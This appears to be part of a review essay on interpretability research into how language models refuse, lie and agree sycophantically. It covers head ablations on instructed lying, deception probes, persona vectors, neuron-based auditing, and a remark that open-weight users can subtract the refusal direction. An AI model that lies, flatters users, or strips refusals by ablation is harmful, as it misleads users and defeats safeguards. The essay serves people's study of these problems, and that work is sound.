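Injecting a vector lets researchers study how later components read it, but not how the model would have produced it. A model that refuses without steering has to write the refusal direction into its own residual stream. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that do this in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters.

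They first measured how refusals changed when they removed the direction from the residual stream at one layer. They then removed it only from the outputs of selected earlier components, and dropped components from the selection one by one as long as most of the effect remained. Removing the direction from the outputs of 28% to 48% of the earlier components was enough to keep 88% to 101% of the effect. This was 10 to 13 components in each model, but each component was a whole attention layer or a whole MLP. Because an attention layer contains many heads, this is a much coarser description than Cheng and colleagues' map of connections.

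In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-Mini, the components outside the selected set produced almost none of the effect. In Mistral-Small-3.2 they produced 17.8% of it, and in Qwen3-4B 34.6%. Siu and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Qwen encode refusal more redundantly. A researcher who found only the main set of components in Qwen would have a sufficient mechanism but would miss other components that write some of the same information.

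Attention layers made the largest individual contributions to the direction, while MLPs made smaller ones spread over many layers. Two MLPs in Qwen had outputs that opposed the refusal direction, but dropping either from the selected set would still have weakened the intervention. The selected components accounted for only 50% to 63% of the direction, even though intervening on them had nearly the full effect on behaviour. Identifying the components that matter for behaviour can therefore leave out much of how the model builds the representation.

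### Heads involved in lying

The evidence on dishonesty itself is less direct, because it mostly comes from models that researchers told to lie. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions and instructed it to answer falsely. They set attention heads to zero one after another, each time adding the head whose removal reduced lying the most. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its rate of wrong answers to about the rate of its ordinary errors, which they call hallucination. This set of heads resembles the small set that Campbell and colleagues had found in a larger Llama model.

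Huan and colleagues also traced some of the steps. The model's chat format places a few fixed tokens between the question and the answer. Around layer 10, these tokens take in information from the subject of the question, such as "Australia", and in the next two layers they take in information from words such as "lie". Around layer 13, the last position uses the result to begin the answer. When the researchers blocked these links, the model lied less well. Setting MLPs to zero at the same tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made it tell the truth. Tracing these steps comes closer than listing important heads to the kind of account Wang and colleagues gave of the indirect object task.

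But the prompts asked for one-word answers, so this is the token-aligned setting that Golechha and Dao considered too easy. For longer answers, the evidence from removing heads comes from one example. When told to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the model described a cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed, it described the founder of Amazon. Removing the heads may work by stopping the model from following the instruction to lie. If so, the same heads might matter much less in a model that lies to achieve some other goal.

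Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared instructed lying with sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each task, Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changed between two versions of a prompt, such as one with an instruction to lie and one with an instruction to be honest. In Mistral-7B, a close relative of Golechha and Dao's model, the top 32 heads for the two tasks had 11 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Across seven models, the shared fraction ranged from 25% to 74%. Pandey also studied "factual lying" in twelve models, but that task only requires the model to judge whether a statement is true, so instructed lying is the better comparison for dishonesty.

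The prompts again followed fixed templates. The sycophancy prompt, for instance, states what the user believes the answer is and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey computed the rankings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so they don't show whether the same heads sustain a misleading answer over several paragraphs.

Pandey used patching to test whether the shared heads have causal effects. For instructed lying in Mistral-7B, connections from these heads restored about 11 times as much of the difference between the two runs as connections from other heads. But for sycophancy in the same model, silencing the shared heads changed the logits only 1.5 times as much as silencing random heads of matching size. When Pandey disabled all the attention heads and restored only shared ones, Mistral never agreed with the user's false belief, no matter how many were restored.

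The function of the heads isn't clear either. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgements hardly changed. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, which helps the model avoid agreeing with the user. In Qwen3-8B, though, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Finding heads that matter for the same tasks in two models doesn't show that they do the same thing in both.

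### What counts as sparse

Whether the later work contradicts Golechha and Dao's conclusion about sparse circuits depends on what "sparse" means. If it means a small share of the model, Cheng and colleagues' refusal circuits look sparse, because they include roughly 10% of the connections. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task included a larger share, 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (18%), though the comparison is rough because heads and connections are different units. The share also depends on the faithfulness threshold, and Cheng and colleagues would have needed larger circuits if they had required 0.95.

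The circuits look much less sparse if "sparse" means small enough for a person to understand. Wang and colleagues could describe what most of their 26 heads did, but nobody has given comparable descriptions of Gemma's 900 connections or Qwen's 16,100. The larger circuits probably also contain many connections that hardly matter. In Llama, 44% of the circuit's connections lead into QK circuits, but freezing every QK circuit reduced the steering effect by no more than 15%. Removing connections that have little effect on whole answers might make the circuits much smaller, but a circuit a few times smaller than Qwen's would still contain thousands of connections.

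The steering vector can also be sparse, meaning that few of its entries matter. Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the entries to zero, depending on the model, and kept most of the effect. Siu and colleagues kept about half of the entries in their main tests. Siu's group chose entries by size, whereas Cheng's used the gradients from their patching method, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A sparse vector would be easier to store and compare, but it wouldn't explain how later components respond to it.

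Redundancy makes it even harder to tell how large a circuit is. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages and found no clear change in sycophancy, even though patching those heads did affect the model's answers. Other components may do the same job when these heads stop contributing. If so, a small set of heads can be sufficient to produce an effect without being necessary for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, similarly warns that a patch's success depends on more than finding the right component. It describes such problems as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

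The results on refusal are strong evidence that the effect of a steering direction can spread unevenly through a model, even over a long answer. They make Golechha and Dao's conclusion look premature, although no one in these studies applied multi-token patching to a dishonesty direction. The results on lying show that a few heads can have large effects in short tasks with a fixed format.

MLPs remain the largest gap in these accounts. Between 47% and 57% of the strongest connections in Cheng and colleagues' circuits lead into MLPs, and removing the steering vector's direct effect on MLPs reduced its success by 45%. They acknowledge not examining the MLPs in depth. Pandey tested 16 MLPs in Qwen2.5-72B and found that 14 changed what the shared heads contributed to the sycophancy direction. But the size of this change did not predict how much an MLP affected the model's answer, so some MLPs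 probably affect the answer in other ways. Golechha and Dao found MLPs hard to analyse because they are nonlinear. This is as much a problem for refusal as for dishonesty, and the steering value vector avoids it only because it describes attention heads.

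## What became of the paper's research proposals and its claims about safety?

How MLPs respond to a direction is only one of the questions that Golechha and Dao left open. They also proposed that researchers should:

- define "feature" more precisely, perhaps using information theory to identify features and causality to arrange them in hierarchies
- study features that no single direction represents
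- find out how a model's components interact with representations and alter them
- watch representations form during training
- describe a model as a map from features of the input to behaviours, which might let findings carry over from one model to another
- begin with a few features and behaviours that matter for a particular task, since finding every feature in a model is much harder.

Researchers have since worked on most of these proposals, though they may not have got the ideas from Golechha and Dao. People were already discussing several of the questions in 2024, and Golechha and Dao cite an early version of one of the main studies.

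### Features with more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) let a feature be several numbers instead of a yes or no. This is useful for representing the day of the week, for example. Under Golechha and Dao's definition, the day of the week would be seven separate features, and nothing in them would show that Tuesday comes after Monday.

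Any two features can pass for one two-dimensional feature if a researcher simply writes them side by side, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for real ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*, that are either statistically independent or never active together. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent. Breeds of dog might never be active together. For independence they use a measure from information theory:

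$$S(f)=\min I(a;b)$$

The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is how many bits *a* provides about *b*, and the minimum is over all rotations. Four equally common points at the corners of a square score zero, because the horizontal coordinate doesn't help predict the vertical one when the axes are parallel to the sides. Seven points spaced evenly around a circle score 1.95 bits, since no rotation makes their coordinates independent. For the days of the week in GPT-2 small, where the points are noisier, Engels and colleagues estimated 0.95 bits.

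They looked for candidates by grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder and reconstructing the model's activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. They also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that these models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months, where counting past Sunday leads back to Monday.

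This is part of the definition Golechha and Dao hoped for. It gives a reason to treat something as one feature instead of two, but it doesn't determine which features count as human-interpretable, and it has no causal hierarchy. It is also compatible with their weighted sum of directions because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a circle lies in a flat plane, which two directions can describe. But neither weight means much without the other, so a researcher who looked at one direction at a time would miss the feature.

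### How components alter a representation

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) went further and traced how a model builds a curved representation and computes with it. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

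When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. The curve makes nearby counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, and it needs fewer dimensions than giving each count its own. Yet a linear probe could predict the count from the residual stream almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Similarly, a direction like Golechha and Dao's truthfulness direction for Llama 2 can classify statements with 95% accuracy even if the model doesn't represent truth along a single line.

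Many attention heads each add part of the curve's shape. Other heads then compare the count with the line width. Their QK circuits rotate one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so that a head responds strongly when a certain number of characters remain. QK circuits make the central comparison here, though Cheng and colleagues had found that such circuits hardly mattered for steering refusal. The model represents the remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count in the six-dimensional subspace with a different count, the model changed where it broke lines.

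For this one task, the study does much of what Golechha and Dao wanted. It maps features of the input to a behaviour and explains how the components transform the representations in between. The text is more natural than a fixed template, although the result still appears in a single token, the newline.

Dishonesty would be much harder to study this way. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and works best for known continuous variables. A researcher can sort activations by character count, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a misleading answer. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, when they used only patching and probing. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. Golechha and Dao's unclear patching results might partly have the same cause, if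 their direction mixes dishonesty with other things.

### Geometry that also appears in random data

Golechha returned to the study of representations with four new co-authors, including Bushnaq. Their post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, appeared in the blog track of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It criticised a paper that, according to ICML's workshop page, had won first prize at the workshop where Golechha and Dao presented theirs.

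The prize-winning paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), reported two patterns in the model Gemma-2B. The vector for a general concept such as "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and the vectors for the members of a category formed the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon.

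Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on data where these patterns should mean nothing or shouldn't appear. They made five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found both patterns again. Both also appeared when they replaced the model's unembedding with a random, untrained one. In a test with emotions, "joy" came out nearly perpendicular to "sadness", although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

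The main reason is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in *n* dimensions equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is a sum of *n* terms, each with a mean of zero and a variance of $1/n^2$, so the sum has a variance of $1/n$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. In two dimensions the standard deviation is 0.71, and a wide range of angles is common. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions it is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

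Park and colleagues also "whiten" the token vectors before measuring angles, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. This pushes the vectors even closer to right angles. Golechha and colleagues illustrate the effect with made-up concepts. Suppose that six tokens, *a* to *f*, have exactly perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs", and call *a* a "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If the vector for a concept is the average of its tokens, then

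$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}})=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$$

So "blegg" is perpendicular to the difference between "lant" and "blegg", just as "animal" is for mammals, although the categories are meaningless. (Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2, but the average matches Park and colleagues' scaling.)

The polytopes have a similar explanation. Each category's vector forms a new corner unless it lies inside the shape formed by the others. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector is so unlikely to lie inside that shape that it becomes a realistic possibility only when the number of categories has about 300 digits.

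These two patterns are not evidence that language models have a geometry of categories, though the models may still have one. By the same arithmetic, two random directions tend to have a similarity near zero, so chance can't explain why Golechha and Dao's dishonesty directions were so similar in neighbouring layers. But the critique also applies to their steering experiment, in which they didn't compare the steering vector with a random one.

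The problem extends beyond geometry. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point to cases where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative, as Golechha and colleagues did with nonsense categories.

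### How representations form in training

Golechha and Dao asked why models form representations at all, and suggested watching the representations emerge. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with versions of a Pythia language model saved at different points in its training. It uses a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for several versions of a model at once. Researchers can then see which features the versions share and which are new.

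After 1 billion tokens of training, many of the important features responded to particular tokens or were hard to interpret. By 286 billion tokens, these had faded and the model had features for general grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. The features kept becoming more abstract after the model's accuracy levelled off, so a researcher who tested only accuracy would have missed the change.

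This describes when features appear, but not why. To find out why, a researcher has to intervene in training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an example from 2022. Induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, form abruptly during training, at about the same time as the model gets much better at learning from its context. Their circuit normally needs two layers, but Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that it could form in one. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never developed, which is much stronger evidence of a causal link than the timing alone.

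No comparable experiment in these sources explains how a direction for dishonesty forms. The survey also notes that nearly all claims of early warning from a model's internals are retrospective, because researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and then look for it in earlier versions. Predicting a behaviour before it appears would be far more useful for safety.

### The case for single neurons

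While some researchers moved from directions to curves, others returned to the individual neurons of MLPs. An equation that Golechha and Dao used to show why MLPs are hard to analyse also shows why this might work. The output of an MLP in Mistral is a sum over its neurons:

$$y=\sum_j a_j(r)\,w_j,\qquad a_j(r)=(W_{in}r)_j\,\mathrm{SiLU}\big((W_{gate}r)_j\big)$$

Here $w_j$ is a fixed vector, the *j*th column of $W_{out}$. The nonlinear part of the computation determines only the amount $a_j$ of each vector. The equation has the same form as Golechha and Dao's weighted sum of directions, but without the ambiguity that comes from having more directions than dimensions. The model computes the weights, so a researcher doesn't need a rule such as sparsity to choose them. But some neurons' vectors may not represent anything a person would recognise.

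Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, including Cammarata's own work on *Zoom In*, had misread the evidence. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Apparently unrelated responses often have a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", and during training it came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". But Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job.

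Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

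Other results concern how many neurons a researcher has to consider. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of that model's neurons, another model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

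However, a small share of a large model's neurons is still a lot of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This suggests that readable neurons alone won't make a large model easy to understand. It doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about what neurons mean, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested.

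A neuron is both a component and a direction, so the choice Golechha and Dao posed between circuits and representations is less sharp. Neurons also offer a way to study MLPs. But dishonesty could involve thousands of neurons, and a researcher would still have to explain how they combine over a long answer.

### Monitoring, auditing and misuse

Golechha and Dao claim that a clear understanding of representations would help with bias, auditing, robustness, toxicity, misalignment and safety in general. They did not test any of these uses, and showed only that they could make a model worse.

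Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for internal signs of dishonesty that might help with detection. They told models to be truthful, told them to be deceptive, or gave them a neutral instruction, and asked whether factual statements were true or false. Llama-3.1-8B was right about 97% of simple statements when told to be truthful and 10% when told to deceive. On the same statements, Mistral-7B-v0.3 was still right 92% of the time when told to deceive, and Gemma-2-2B fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. These results don't support the paper's claim that all the models tested readily followed the deceptive instruction.

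They then examined Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B at the last token before the answer. Linear probes could predict whether the model was about to output "True" or "False" under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Detecting a lie requires finding a conflict between the answer and what the model represents as true. Predicting the answer is not enough, since anyone can read it a moment later.

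Sparse autoencoder features came closer to separating honest from deceptive runs. In Llama, the truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features, while the deceptive instruction caused a large shift around layers 10 to 15 on statements about cities. The shift also appeared on more varied claims, for which a two-dimensional plot of the activations no longer separated true statements from false ones. But the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly" that the others don't, so the features may respond to the instruction rather than to lying. A monitor built on them could therefore miss the more worrying case of a model that lies without being told to.

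*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Their method finds a trait's direction automatically from a description of the trait. When fine-tuning changed a model's personality, the change correlated strongly with movement along the matching direction. Chen and colleagues could also flag training examples likely to cause a trait by projecting the data onto its direction before fine-tuning.

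More surprisingly, they could limit a trait by steering the model toward it during fine-tuning. This is probably because the steering vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it. The result is good evidence for Golechha and Dao's claim that representations can help with misalignment, though it covers only traits that researchers already know to look for. According to the survey, no published system yet combines monitoring, intervention and re-testing in a large training run.

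There is now some direct evidence that neurons are useful for auditing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A safety team that has labelled examples may therefore get a better detector without understanding the representation.

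Golechha and Dao also warned that understanding representations better could make it easier to steer models into harmful behaviour. The risk is real, since anyone who can modify a model's activations, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can subtract its refusal direction, as Cheng and colleagues did. Golechha and Dao expected the same knowledge to help with defences, but a defence that runs alongside an open model won't stop someone who can switch it off.

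### Reception

Acceptance at the ICML workshop is modest evidence of the paper's quality. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance, but ICML did not expect them to read appendices. In one appendix, Golechha and Dao explain why they scored patches by the whole distribution of tokens, and add that they are "still unsure if this is principled". Their argument about larger effects from patching pairs of components depends on that measure.

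The clearest continuation of the paper is Golechha's later critique of feature geometry. It repeats the call for a framework that connects how researchers find a representation, how the model uses it and how well it works for steering. It also makes the familiar complaint that Park and colleagues' formal definitions apply only to concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which leaves out truthfulness and sycophancy. Other later work on the same questions may not be a response to the paper. Cheng and colleagues, for example, compared steered and unsteered runs in much the same way as the paper but did not cite it.
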